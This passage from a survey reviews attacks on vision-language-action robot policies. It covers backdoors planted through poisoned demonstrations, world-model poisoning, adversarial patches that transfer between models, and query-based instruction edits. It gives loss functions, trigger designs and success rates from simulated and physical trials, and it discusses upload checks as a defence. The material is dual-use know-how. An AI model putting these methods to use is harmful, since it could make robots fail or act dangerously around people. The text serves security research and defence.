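Only the first row's results come from a physical robot. The results also measure different things, so the attack with the lowest poisoning rate isn't necessarily the strongest. Making a robot fail the user's task takes less precise training than making it complete the attacker's. On OpenVLA's Goal tasks, GoBA made the robot fail the user's task in 97.5% of runs but complete the attacker's task in only 53.0%.

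#### Picking up the wrong object

Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker can add recordings but doesn't know which model someone will train on them. For the poisoned recordings, people operated a simulated arm to pick up a box with a toxic warning label, while the instruction still named the user's task. A 10% poisoning rate means five or six bad recordings for every 50 good ones.

Each triggered run is classed by its outcome: the arm touches nothing, it tries the attacker's task and fails, or it succeeds. OpenVLA tried and failed in 33% to 41% of runs and succeeded in 53% to 63%, so it had learned the attacker's task but often couldn't complete it. π0 succeeded in at least 95% of runs in every task group, which fits its better performance on ordinary tasks. Improving a policy may therefore also make the attack more successful.

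The robot also often failed to complete the attacker's task when the trigger object was hard to grasp. With a knife as the trigger, it completed the task in only 25.6% of runs and tried but failed in another 59.0%, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues report on their project page. Adding a second trigger object far from the first lowered completion by 7.3 points, while adding a third close to the first lowered it by up to 35.1 points. The object's colour and size had less effect, at least on whether the backdoor worked at all.

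They also tried changing only where the robot puts the user's object, and this failed. In the earlier kitchen example, teaching the arm to set the carrot down beside the pot whenever a certain cloth is present also changes only the destination, so it may be harder than teaching the arm to grab the cloth. This may be because the arm must do most of the normal task first and depart from it only at the end, when the trigger may no longer influence its movements much.

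#### Carrying out a longer task

BackdoorVLA replaces the actions in a few demonstrations with a complete sequence from another task. It also adds an object to the scene and a phrase to the instruction, which together are meant to trigger the attack. Li and colleagues argue that backdoors suit this purpose better than adversarial patches because training can teach a policy something it couldn't do before.

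Their simulated tests don't establish this advantage. Li and colleagues took the attacker's sequences from the same benchmark as the clean demonstrations, so the policy could have learned those movements from clean data. OpenVLA completed the attacker's sequence in 100% of runs on the Object tasks but only 19.2% on the Long tasks. They suggest that the Long tasks are too varied for a few poisoned examples to cover. SpatialVLA completed the attacker's sequence in 21.0% of Long runs, but it completed only 19.0% of the user's Long tasks without the trigger, so its difficulty with these tasks probably explains much of its low score.

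Averaged over the three models, the attack succeeded more often with the phrase alone (66.7% of runs) than with both triggers (58.4%) or the object alone (46.2%). On OpenVLA's Goal tasks, it succeeded in 100% of runs with the phrase and 5.3% with the object. The phrase may be easier to learn because its text is always the same, while the object's appearance changes with the camera and the scene. A combined trigger may still suit an attacker who wants to avoid setting off the backdoor by accident.

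More poisoned data helped on average, but not consistently:

| Average completion of the attacker's task | 2% poisoned | 4% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 61.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| SpatialVLA | 51.1% | 51.6% | 62.7% |
| π0-FAST | 28.1% | 43.2% | 41.4% |

π0-FAST's 43.2% differs from the 48.2% that Li and colleagues report elsewhere for what appears to be the same set-up. Its result on the Spatial tasks went from 44.4% to 82.2% and back to 41.1% as the poisoning rate increased. Differences of a few points between attacks are therefore hard to interpret.

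Li and colleagues also chose how long to train each model based partly on how well the attack worked. The attack's success rate rose at first, then declined with further training. An attacker who only contributes data can't control when the developer stops training, so the success rate in practice could be lower than reported.

They then trained π0-FAST for a physical Franka arm, with a blue cube and a phrase as the trigger. The user's task was to put a blue cup on a plate. When triggered, one model was trained to throw a piece of fried chicken in the bin instead, and another to put the chicken on the plate. The attacker's task succeeded 50% of the time on average with the trigger, nearly as often as the policy completed its normal task without it (60%).

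The *AttackVLA* benchmark suggests that backdoors work across more kinds of policy than patches do. OpenVLA failed in every run with either the discrepancy patch or the BadVLA backdoor. SpatialVLA failed in only 39.5% of runs with the patch but in at least 98% with the backdoor, though both figures include failures that would have happened without an attack. The comparison also strongly favors the backdoor because it is trained into each model.

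#### Missing by a small distance

SilentDrift takes advantage of action chunks. Each command in a chunk is a small change in position, so errors $\delta_i$ in its $K$ commands add up before the policy sees another picture. The arm ends up off course by

$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\delta_i$$

An error of 1 millimetre per command adds up to 5 centimetres over a chunk of 50. Xu and colleagues add such errors only when the gripper approaches the object, and increase them gradually according to the curve

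$$S(u)=6u^5-15u^4+10u^3$$

where $u$ runs from 0 at the start of the attack to 1 at the end. The curve is flat at both ends, which is meant to avoid the sudden changes in speed that a filter could detect.

The published formula doesn't quite achieve this. It adds the curve to the movement commands, and each command is a change in position, so the extra speed is highest when the attack ends. If the recording continues, the extra speed then drops to zero in a single step. Smoothness wasn't necessary for the attack, since a constant error worked about as well.

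Xu and colleagues found that the attack was much more effective when the policy executed four actions per picture instead of one, and somewhat more effective still when it executed more than four. Executing fewer actions per picture would therefore give some protection, but it takes more computing time.

Syeda and Elmahallawy couldn't reproduce the attack on SmolVLA. At the same 2% rate, they measured 0% success on two datasets from physical arms. But they counted a success only if the first action in the chunk matched a particular target, which is a poor test for a drift that builds up over many actions. They also found that the trigger strongly changed the policy's predicted movements, so the attack may have had an effect that their measure missed. Only full runs could show whether it made the robot fail.

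### Poses that activate a backdoor

A trigger can also be the robot's own joint position. *State Backdoor* (2026) introduced this idea for VLAs. It describes an attack that pairs a particular robot state with actions the attacker chose, so the scene needs no suspicious object.

Syeda and Elmahallawy combine a pose with tags in the instruction. In their simpler version, 10% of episodes contain the pose, an activation tag and the wrong action. Another 10% contain the same pose, a suppression tag and the correct action. Since the pose is identical in both groups, the policy has to use the tag to select the action.

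On SmolVLA, with the pose and the activation tag, the first predicted action matched the attacker's target on 67% of frames for a cube-sorting task and 66% for a pick-and-place task. It never matched with the suppression tag, and the backdoor doesn't produce the target action with no tag either. But with the pose and no tag, the predicted action was close to normal on only 24% of frames, compared with 95% with the suppression tag. The suppression tag therefore hid a problem that the poisoned policy had with that pose even when nobody activated the backdoor.

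Ordinary words such as "disrupt" did not activate the attack, but an unfamiliar tag in the same format activated it on 48% of frames. The policy seems to have partly learned to respond to the brackets around the word rather than its meaning.

These results come from 100 recorded frames per dataset, with no robot carrying out the actions. They also depend on how close a prediction must be to the target to count as a match. On the cube-sorting task, the match rate ranged from 44% with the strictest threshold tested to 83% with the loosest. Syeda and Elmahallawy filmed a physical arm that appeared to respond to the tags, but they scripted its movements and didn't use a poisoned policy.

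Their attacker also needs more than the ability to contribute to a dataset. In the poisoned episodes, the policy receives the trigger pose at every step, even when the arm has moved elsewhere. Placing the arm in that pose at the start would supply the trigger only briefly. To keep it present, an attacker would have to alter the joint readings before they reach the model.

### Why one poisoning attempt ruined the policy

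These attacks succeeded while mostly preserving normal performance, which seems to contradict an earlier result. In one comparison in *BadVLA*, adding pictures that contained the trigger and were paired with random actions to the training data produced a policy that failed every task, even without the trigger.

Much of the difference probably comes from the action labels. GoBA, BackdoorVLA and the trigger-word attack all pair the trigger with a consistent movement, so a network that learns to recognise the trigger can predict that movement and lower its training loss. When the actions are random, the network cannot predict them, and recognising the trigger helps much less. If the network fails to distinguish triggered images from clean ones, it may learn to produce the random actions in ordinary scenes.

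This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a small share of random actions shouldn't reduce normal success to zero. The amount of poisoned data or another part of the set-up may also have contributed. An experiment that changed only the action labels, with the same poisoning rate and training, would test the explanation directly. In any case, the failure of one badly designed attack is weak evidence of what a careful contributor could do.

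### Safe recordings that produce unsafe ones

A developer who watches every supplied recording might still end up with poisoned data, because some developers also generate extra demonstrations using world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change. A text-conditioned world model takes a starting picture and a written instruction, then generates a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. Another network estimates which actions would produce the movements in the video.

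Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, consider a company that sells demonstrations. Their attack would work like this:

1. The company records a robot doing a harmless task and makes tiny changes to the pixels.
2. The buyer watches the recording and finds nothing wrong. A policy trained directly on it would also behave normally.
3. The buyer gives a frame to a world model with a harmless instruction, such as putting a toy train in a gift box.
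4. The altered pixels make the world model generate a video of the robot putting a bomb in the box instead.
5. The buyer trains a policy on the generated video and its estimated actions.

To find the pixel changes, the attacker compares the world model's internal representations. If $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one, $t$ the harmless instruction and $t_{\text{bad}}$ the dangerous one, the aim is to minimise

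$$\mathbb{E}\left[D\big(S(x',t),\ S(x,t_{\text{bad}})\big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|\le\beta$$

Here $S$ represents how the picture and instruction together shape the video, $D$ is a distance, and $\beta$ limits how much the picture can change. The calculation requires the world model's weights. Rathbun and colleagues argue that this requirement is realistic because training a world model is so expensive that most developers will use a public one.

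They tested Cosmos-Predict 2.5, an open world model, with nine dangerous objects. For each object, they altered five pictures and generated four videos from each. Averaging their results over the nine objects gives these rates of dangerous behaviour in the videos:

| Camera position | Vague instruction | Specific instruction | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different from training | 41.7% | 26.1% | 1.1% |
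| Same as in training | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.6% |

The buyer can make the attack harder by writing more specific instructions, but the seller chooses the objects and camera position and can pick ones unfamiliar to the world model. Results also varied between objects. With the unfamiliar camera position and a vague instruction, the attack succeeded in every video with a gun but in only 20% of those with a bomb.

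Rathbun and colleagues didn't get as far as poisoning a VLA. The generated videos sometimes showed objects appearing from nowhere or the gripper holding them in impossible ways, and the network that estimates actions didn't work well enough on the new scenes. The poor quality of synthetic data protects VLA developers from this attack for now, but it will protect them less as world models improve.

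They did complete the attack on a much simpler policy, trained by reinforcement learning to move around a wall in simulation. The policy trained inside a world model that predicted the result of each action. The researchers altered 5% of the starting pictures so that the predictions collapsed unless the policy chose the attacker's action, which made that action the best choice during training. Across five training runs, the policies performed normally without the trigger but tended to choose the attacker's action when the trigger appeared.

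### What could catch poisoned recordings on upload

Bühler and Schutera note that public robot datasets don't guarantee the integrity of their contributors. Their experiment starts with the poisoned episodes already in the training data, so it doesn't test whether a hub such as Hugging Face, or a developer using its datasets, would have rejected them. Scanning uploads for malware would not be enough, because a poisoned episode can consist entirely of images, text and numbers.

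Checking whether an episode's actions match its images would be more useful. In the trigger-word attack, the recorded actions would move the arm to a new position, but the images show it standing still. SilentDrift changes the actions but leaves the images unchanged apart from the trigger, so the video still shows a successful grasp. Replaying the actions in simulation could reveal both mismatches.

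GoBA would pass that test because its arm really made the recorded movements. A reviewer could instead compare the video with the instruction and notice that the robot picked up a toxic box when the user had asked for soup. With 22,900 episodes, a developer would probably have to automate this comparison. A world-model attack would pass both checks because the supplied recording is correct, so the developer would also have to inspect the generated videos. Rathbun and colleagues tried two existing kinds of automatic filter on such videos and found them unreliable or completely ineffective without further adaptation.

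Records of who collected each episode, and with which robot, would help developers remove all data from a contributor they no longer trusted, but would not reveal malicious contributors in advance. These experiments also do not show how common such contributors are, because the researchers poisoned data for their own tests and did not search public datasets for existing attacks.

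## Do attacks built on open models work on closed robots?

Most of the run-time attacks described so far use the victim's weights, which some developers keep secret. An attacker could still compute a patch on an open policy and hope that it works on a closed one. If it does, releasing weights would also endanger robots that never ran the released model, and experiments on open policies would reveal weaknesses in closed ones.

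Researchers usually test whether attacks transfer to closed robots by computing an attack on one open model, the surrogate, and trying it on another, the victim, without using the victim's weights. They call this a black-box test, although anyone could download the victim. The test's relevance to a proprietary robot depends on how closely the surrogate and victim are related.

### Why a patch might carry over

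Zhou, Wei and colleagues found in their backdoor study that fine-tuning mostly changes a policy's action head, so fine-tuned versions of the same policy process images in much the same way. A patch that disturbs the visual features of one version may therefore work on another, but a patch tuned to particular action tokens may do little to a model that doesn't use action tokens.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, turn this idea into an attack called UPA-RFAS. They assume that the victim's visual features $f_v$ are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's features $f_s$, with an error $e$:

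$$f_v(x) = f_s(x)A + e(x)$$

If a patch shifts the surrogate's features by $\Delta_s$, the shift $\Delta_v$ in the victim then satisfies

$$\|\Delta_v\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta_s\| - \varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on how much the patch can change the error. A large enough shift in the surrogate should therefore force some shift in the victim.

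In practice, the guarantee is weak. A linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features, so $\varepsilon$ could be large. If the victim ignores even one direction that the surrogate represents, $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero and the inequality gives no guarantee. A shift in features also may not cause a wrong movement.

UPA-RFAS pushes the surrogate's features away from their normal values. It also draws the model's attention to the patch, makes the patch resemble phrases such as "pick up" and "left", and trains it against small changes to the image that weaken its effect. The feature terms account for most of the attack's effect. In one transfer test, the victim succeeded in 61.5% of runs under the full attack and 85.8% when the attack lacked those terms. Removing any one of the other three parts changed the result by two points or less, which could be chance with 400 runs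 per figure.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, target the robot's visual sense of its own body. Wang and colleagues had noticed that some of their patches came to look like arm joints. Fu and colleagues argue that a policy has to find its arm in the picture before it can plan a movement, whatever form its actions take. Their patch is meant to hide the real arm from the model and pass for the arm itself. With $z_i$ and $z'_i$ for the features of image region $i$ without and with the patch, it minimises

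$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i W_i\cos(z'_i, z_i)}{\sum_i W_i} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{arm}}$$

The left-hand term moves the picture's features away from their normal values, with more weight $W_i$ on regions the model attends to. The other term makes the patch's features resemble those of words such as "arm" and "claw", or of the real arm.

The left-hand term is less specific than the explanation suggests, because its weights run only from 1 to 3. It therefore disrupts features across the whole picture, much as UPA-RFAS does. Without this term, the attack was hardly better than the baselines. Both arm-related terms helped, but the experiments don't show how much of the transfer depends on the model processing the patch as if it were the robot's arm.

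An attacker may not need a robot policy at all. Most VLAs start from a public vision-language model, and Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, compute patches only on that ancestor. One version scrambles the visual features that the projector passes to the language model. Another looks for traces of the words that matter in the instruction, such as "bowl", inside the language model. If $h_i$ is the model's internal state for image region $i$ and $w_q$ is the vector it uses to output the word $q$, the trace is

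$$s_i(q) = \mathrm{norm}(h_i)^\top w_q$$

The patch lowers this score where it is normally high. A third version combines both objectives.

### Results from close relatives to unrelated models

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to world action models, which are robot policies built on models trained to predict how a scene will change. They computed their patches on one such model, FastWAM, and tested them on two others and two VLAs.

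The table gives average success rates in LIBERO, ordered roughly by how closely the surrogate and victim are related. OpenVLA and UniVLA descend from Prismatic, and π0.5 descends from PaliGemma. Where an attack has several versions, the table shows results for Pang and colleagues' combined patch computed on LIBERO images, Lu and colleagues' patch from simulated data, and one of two similar patches by Liu and colleagues.

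| Patch computed on | Tested on | No patch | Random patch | Attack patch | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (Spatial) | OpenVLA for the other three task groups | 71.3% | 66.5% | 0.1% | Fu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all groups | 98.3% | – | 5.8% | Lu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group | 97.0% | – | 43.5% | Lu and colleagues |
| Prismatic | OpenVLA | 68.8% | 49.0% | 33.2% | Pang and colleagues |
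| Prismatic | UniVLA | 93.1% | 67.6% | 46.0% | Pang and colleagues |
| OpenVLA (Spatial) | UniVLA | 95.0% | 93.2% | 26.5% | Fu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA (Spatial) | CronusVLA | 91.8% | 90.5% | 79.0% | Fu and colleagues |
| PaliGemma | π0.5 | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% | Pang and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | π0 | 92.0% | – | 86.0% | Lu and colleagues |
| FastWAM | LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% | Liu and colleagues |
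| FastWAM | Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| FastWAM | OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| FastWAM | π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% | Liu and colleagues |

#### Siblings

Attacks transfer easily between versions of OpenVLA, as Wang and colleagues had already found. Transfer to OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same base but a different action head, depends heavily on how its developers fine-tuned it. The same patch left OpenVLA-OFT with a success rate of 5.8% when they trained one model on all four task groups and 43.5% when they trained a separate model for each. When Lu and colleagues computed the patch on base OpenVLA from real recordings, the figures were 40.3% and 61.5%. An attacker wouldn't know these details of a closed robot's training.

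#### Shared backbones

Fu and colleagues report an average failure rate of 61.6% across eleven models other than the surrogate. Three of the eleven are OpenVLA variants, which failed almost every time. Without them, the average is 47.3%. The results also vary between versions of one model. UniVLA failed in every run on Object tasks but in only 25.2% of runs on Goal tasks.

A plain picture of a robot arm made OpenVLA fail 66.2% of Spatial tasks, compared with 26.8% for random noise, which supports the idea that the arm's appearance matters. But the same picture made UniVLA and CronusVLA fail only about 10% of the time on average, hardly more than noise did, so not all of these models are vulnerable to the arm's appearance alone.

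The comparison with older attacks is also doubtful. Fu and colleagues computed Wang and colleagues' discrepancy patch on base OpenVLA using real recordings and measured failure rates of 36.2% on Object tasks and 28.4% on Goal tasks. Wang and colleagues had reported 100% on both for what appears to be the same set-up. Fu and colleagues may have optimised the patch for too few steps or placed it differently in the image, so the new method's lead is probably smaller than it looks.

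#### The ancestor

The three versions of Pang and colleagues' attack reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 68.8% to between 33% and 41%. A plain grey patch of the same size reduced it to 48.2%, so a patch with no optimisation caused more than half of the drop that even the best version did. Pang and colleagues put the patches at random places in the picture, where they could cover the objects. This probably explains why the control patches did so much damage.

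The part of the effect that comes from optimising the patch depends on ancestry. Patches from LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language backbone but has a different vision encoder, left task success at about 44% to 45%. Patches from PaliGemma did no better than random noise, even though PaliGemma and OpenVLA both use a SigLIP encoder. Sharing one component therefore helped the attacker little. Patches computed on Prismatic from real recordings worked about as well as those computed from LIBERO images, so having the right ancestor model matters more to the attacker than having images of the victim's tasks.

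Patches computed on PaliGemma, π0.5's ancestor, almost completely failed against π0.5. Pang and colleagues suggest that training changed PaliGemma's internal features too much, and that flow matching smooths out disturbances as it generates a movement. The smoothing explanation is hard to reconcile with Tae and Lee's results, because patches they computed with π0.5's own weights made it fail almost every time. Changed features are a more plausible cause, though no experiment separated the two. Surprisingly, a patch computed on OpenVLA did more damage to π0.5 than the PaliGemma patches did, leaving its success rate at 82.9% to 87.7%.

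#### Different architectures

The results so far suggest that attacks transfer less well the more the target model differs from the one they were built on. Liu and colleagues' results are an exception, since their patch reduced success to 26.0% on π0 but only to 32.5% on FastWAM, the model they computed it on.

Their method also goes against the advice to target visual features. It disturbs FastWAM's internal features $H$ at the last point before the model turns them into movements. One version maximises the relative change between the normal features and the patched features $H'$,

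$$D = \frac{\|H'-H\|}{\|H\|}$$

and the other maximises the angle between them. When Liu and colleagues also computed UPA-RFAS on FastWAM and tested it under the same conditions, it left higher average success rates on all four victims.

The patch's position seems to matter at least as much as its pattern. Liu and colleagues put a 25-centimetre square patch under the object the robot had to handle. With the first version of the patch there, π0 succeeded 24.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% to 77.0% when the same patch was elsewhere on the table. A random patch under the object reduced FastWAM's success rate from 95.5% to 62.3%. An attacker who can put a large pattern exactly where the robot works can therefore make it fail much more often without using any model to design the pattern.

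Optimising the patch still had a large effect on some tasks. Cosmos Policy completed every Object task with the random patch and only 7% with the optimised one. On Spatial tasks, the drop was much smaller, from 89% to 74%.

Where the patch is placed also affects which part of the task fails. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object. Only 7 of 300 runs succeeded, and in 90% of the failures the robot had already moved the first object. They didn't report results for a random patch in this test, so some of this effect may come from having any large pattern under the object. They also report that printed versions of both their patches disrupted a physical robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for those trials.

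### Attacks that don't need a surrogate

Keeping weights secret doesn't prevent an attacker from trying different inputs and seeing what the robot does. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, train a language model to do this with instructions. It can change letters, such as typing "rnug" for "mug", swap words, or add a clause. The robot then attempts the task in simulation with the original and the altered instruction, and the attacker model receives the reward

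$$R = R_{\text{attack}} - \lambda P$$

where $R_{\text{attack}}$ measures the damage and $P$ penalises conspicuous edits and extra editing steps. Reinforcement learning then makes successful kinds of edit more likely. At no point does the method use the victim's weights or gradients.

Wu and colleagues tested SABER on six VLAs, including π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, that normally complete more than 90% of LIBERO tasks. On average, it reduced task success by 20.6%. When trained for other goals, it made action sequences 55% longer and increased violations such as collisions and excessive force by 33%. SABER did far less damage than the patches in the table that transferred well, but it worked without any model related to the victim.

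As with VLA-Fool, part of this damage may come from robots correctly following the altered instruction. Small typing errors are better evidence of a weakness in the policy, though spelling correction might stop many of them, as it did with Puthumanaillam and colleagues' misspellings.

Secrecy still makes the attack harder. SABER learns from many attempts, each compared with a clean run from the same starting point, and its reward for violations uses contact and joint data from the simulator. On a physical robot, a thousand one-minute attempts would take nearly 17 hours, not counting the time to put the objects back. However, anyone who buys one robot could run those attempts in private and then use the result on other robots of the same model. Limiting access and the number of queries would help when the policy runs on the company's server, but not when it runs inside the robot, because the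 owner can then make unlimited attempts.

Hiding which open model a closed model was built from may also help. Pang and colleagues note that their attack becomes much harder if the attacker doesn't know the original model. A company that keeps its weights secret but announces which open model it started from loses some of this protection.

### From open victims to proprietary robots

None of these five studies names a proprietary policy as a victim. Lu and colleagues don't name the model in their small trial on a physical robot. Researchers have jailbroken a commercial robot dog, but they did it through the language model directing the robot, so the result is little evidence of whether patches work on closed robots.

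The argument for using open policies as proxies assumes that closed policies have the same kinds of weakness, and that a particular patch computed on an open model will work on a particular closed robot. The first claim is plausible, because researchers with access to the weights have made policies that use action tokens, direct regression and flow matching fail almost every time, and keeping the weights secret does not make a model more robust. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. When such patches were tested on other open models, the results ranged from making the policy fail almost every time to having no measurably greater effect than a random patch.

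Several features of a commercial robot could widen the gap:

- **Private training data.** Training on a company's own recordings could change the visual features as much as π0.5's training apparently did. Light fine-tuning of a public model would leave the robot closer to the sibling cases.
- **Several cameras.** A patch may be visible to one camera and hidden from another. This isn't reliable protection, because Liu and colleagues computed one patch to work in both a table view and a wrist view.
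- **Controllers.** Lu and colleagues suggest that smoothing of the arm's movements makes physical robots harder to attack, and they use this to explain why their patches from real recordings transferred less well. But they measured that difference in simulation, where both kinds of patch faced the same controller, so the idea remains untested.
- **Safety layers.** Force limits and collision detectors might prevent injuries but not failed tasks, so they may not deter an attacker who only wants to halt a production line.

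Some of these differences could help the attacker. A company's robot might do the same few tasks in the same place all day, which would make it easier to put a patch under the right object.

A company could test the transfer claim without releasing its weights. It would need to print published patches, put them in its robot's workspace, and report how often the robot completed its tasks with them and with blank and random patches of the same size.

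## Attacks tested on physical robots

How a printed patch appears to the policy depends on the printer, the room's lighting and the camera. For most of the patches described so far, researchers bypassed all three by editing the image digitally. Researchers use the word "physical" for three quite different tests, only one of which involves a robot.

### Three meanings of "physical"

In the weakest kind of "physical" test, researchers compute a patch from real camera recordings and then test it in simulation. Han and colleagues report such results under the heading "Physical", where their white-box patches made OpenVLA fail every run. The failure rates without a patch are identical under "Simulated" and "Physical" (23.5% on average) because both use the same simulated arm. Lu and colleagues use the label in the same way. These tests show whether a patch made from one set of images works on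 another, but the researchers don't print the patch or film it with a camera.

A simulator can also render the attack as an object in the scene instead of pasting it onto the rendered image. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a textured ball. A pattern rendered this way shrinks with distance and disappears behind the gripper, as a real one would, but the light and the camera are still simulated.

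Only the third kind of test involves printing the patch or building the object and putting it in front of a real robot.

### From the screen to the table

Printers and cameras both change colours, so a patch that works on screen may look different by the time it reaches the model. Huang and colleagues print a board of reference colours, photograph it, and train a network of fewer than 400 parameters to predict the photographed colours from the original ones. They then optimise the patch using the predicted colours.

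They correct for viewing angle with a homography, the standard formula for how a flat surface appears to a camera:

$$\lambda\begin{bmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{bmatrix}=H\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $(u,v)$ is a point on the patch, $(x,y)$ is the pixel where it appears, $\lambda$ is a scale factor, and the 3 × 3 matrix $H$ depends on where the camera and the table are. If someone bumps the camera, $H$ is slightly wrong, so Huang and colleagues also optimise the patch over random distortions. The formula assumes the patch is flat, so it doesn't hold for a creased tablecloth.

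Both corrections require the attacker to know something about the victim's camera, which is a stronger assumption than that the attacker can leave a piece of paper on a table.

Objects covering the patch are a bigger problem for the attack. In simulation, TRAP made GraspVLA complete the attacker's task in 75.8% of runs. The rate fell to 8.6% when an object covered a tenth of the patch at its edge, and to zero when it covered a quarter.

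Blur may have little effect on patch attacks. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* describes a patch that made simulated robots fail 81.0% of the time, and 80.2% of the time when the researchers blurred every picture. However, the test didn't reproduce the blur from a moving wrist camera, which smears the image in one direction.

Controllers on real robots may also smooth the arm's movements. Yang and colleagues optimise their ball partly to make the arm change direction at every step, and smoothing could dampen these changes. They measured how far the arm strayed from its path only in simulation, so their real trials don't show whether smoothing dampened these changes.

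People may notice the patch. Han and colleagues scored their patches' appearance with six automatic image-quality measures, and Huang and colleagues measured how much fine, noise-like detail theirs contained. Neither group asked people whether the patches looked suspicious.

### The trials

The table lists the trials on physical robots. Wang and colleagues' discrepancy patch is the oldest of these attacks.

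| Attack | Robot and policy | Attacker's access | Trials | The attacker wins if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy patch | Arm, OpenVLA | Weights | 100 | The user's task fails | Failure in over 43% |
| Partially observable patch, bottle into pot | ROKAE arm, OpenVLA | Attention maps and gradients | 50 with patch, 50 without | The user's task fails | Task success fell from 72% to 12% |
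| Partially observable patch, toy tiger between bowls | ROKAE arm, OpenVLA | Attention maps and gradients | 50 with patch, 50 without | The user's task fails | Task success fell from 58% to 8% |
| Textured ball | Two-armed Aloha, RDT | Outputs, in a simulator | Not stated | The user's task fails | Task success fell from 43.2% to 17.6% |
| Textured ball | Two-armed Aloha, π0 | Outputs, in a simulator | Not stated | The user's task fails | Task success fell from 60.2% to 28.4% |
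| TRAP, patch on bare table | Franka arm, GraspVLA | Weights | 15 | The arm picks up a knife | 5 of 15 |
| TRAP, tablecloth | Franka arm, GraspVLA | Weights | 50 | The arm picks up a knife | 19 of 50 |
| TRAP, smoother tablecloth | Franka arm, GraspVLA | Weights | 50 | The arm picks up a knife | 17 of 50 |
| DURA | Franka arm | – | Not stated | The arm takes the chosen action | Shown in pictures |

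So few trials leave wide margins of error. If the attacker wins a share $\hat p$ of $n$ trials, the Wilson 95% interval for the true rate is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

The 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 58% for 5 of 15, 26% to 52% for 19 of 50, and 34% to 53% for 43 of 100. The discrepancy patch made OpenVLA fail every run in simulation but only 43% of runs on the physical arm, a difference far too large to be chance. The patch may not have caused all of those physical failures, since OpenVLA failed 28% and 42% of the time on the ROKAE arm with no patch. Measuring the patch's effect requires comparing the 43% with the same arm's failure rate on the same tasks without the patch.

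Han and colleagues demonstrated DURA on a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. When they put the printed patch in view, the arm took the action they had chosen and stayed still. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch stopped the arm, but an ordinary picture might have done the same. They give no success rate.

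Lu and colleagues' small trial on a physical robot isn't in the table because they don't name the policy.

### A patch made from the start of a run

Most patch attacks assume that the attacker can develop the patch using complete runs. The partially observable attack assumes that the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 frames and must use one fixed patch for the rest of the run. The paper describes the attacker's access as grey-box, but the method computes gradients through the model, which usually requires the weights.

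The attack first chooses where to place the patch. It reads the model's attention from the instruction's words to each part of the last frame the attacker saw. It then picks the square with the highest total attention, which covers about 3.5% of the image.

The pattern has two jobs. One is to pull the model's attention away from the objects in the instruction, so that the word "bowl" no longer points to the bowl. The other is to bend the arm's path. The method extends the path so far in 100 possible directions and picks the one that creates the sharpest bend, using the curvature

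$$\kappa(t)=\frac{\|r'(t)\times r''(t)\|}{\|r'(t)\|^3}$$

where $r(t)$ is the gripper's position along the path. Let $d_{n,t}$ be the distance that the attention for noun $n$ moves in frame $t$, $\hat a_t$ the direction in which the patched model moves the arm, and $u$ the chosen direction. The patch then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\sum_n d_{n,t}^2-\lambda\sum_t\cos(\hat a_t,u)$$

When trained on 30 frames, the patch made OpenVLA fail 81.0% of simulated runs on average, compared with 58.9% for a discrepancy patch trained on the same frames. Removing the attention term lowered the failure rate to 64.2%, and removing the path term lowered it to 67.0%. With only 10 frames, the full attack caused 58.7% of runs to fail.

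Some of this effect may come from the patch hiding the object the robot needs rather than from the patch's pattern, since the part of the image that gets the most attention from the instruction's words is often that object. Testing a blank patch in the same place would have shown how much of the effect comes from hiding the object.

The simulated failure rates also can't be compared directly with those in other studies. With 10 frames, the discrepancy patch caused failure in only 12.0% of Long runs, but OpenVLA failed 46.3% of those tasks without a patch in Wang and colleagues' tests. The patch's developers may have counted only runs that the robot completes without an attack.

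Computing a patch takes about 50 seconds on a data-centre processor. At six actions a second, the longest run that LIBERO allows on Spatial tasks lasts about 37 seconds, so the run would end before the patch was ready to print. The attack makes more sense against a robot that repeats one job all day, because the attacker can record the start of one run and disrupt later ones.

For the physical trials, the developers printed an 18-centimetre square patch and mounted it on a rigid support roughly facing the camera, which avoids most of the distortion from viewing angle. Success fell by 60 percentage points on the bottle task (95% interval 42 to 72) and by 50 on the tiger task (32 to 64), so something about the printed board clearly disrupted the robot.

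The test did not include a blank or random board on the same support for comparison. In Han and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 points. A similar effect here would explain a quarter to a third of the drop, and the optimised pattern would still explain most of it.

### A textured ball in the workspace

Yang and colleagues wanted one object that would disrupt many tasks and more than one policy. They used a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres, about the size of a tennis ball, and optimised only its surface.

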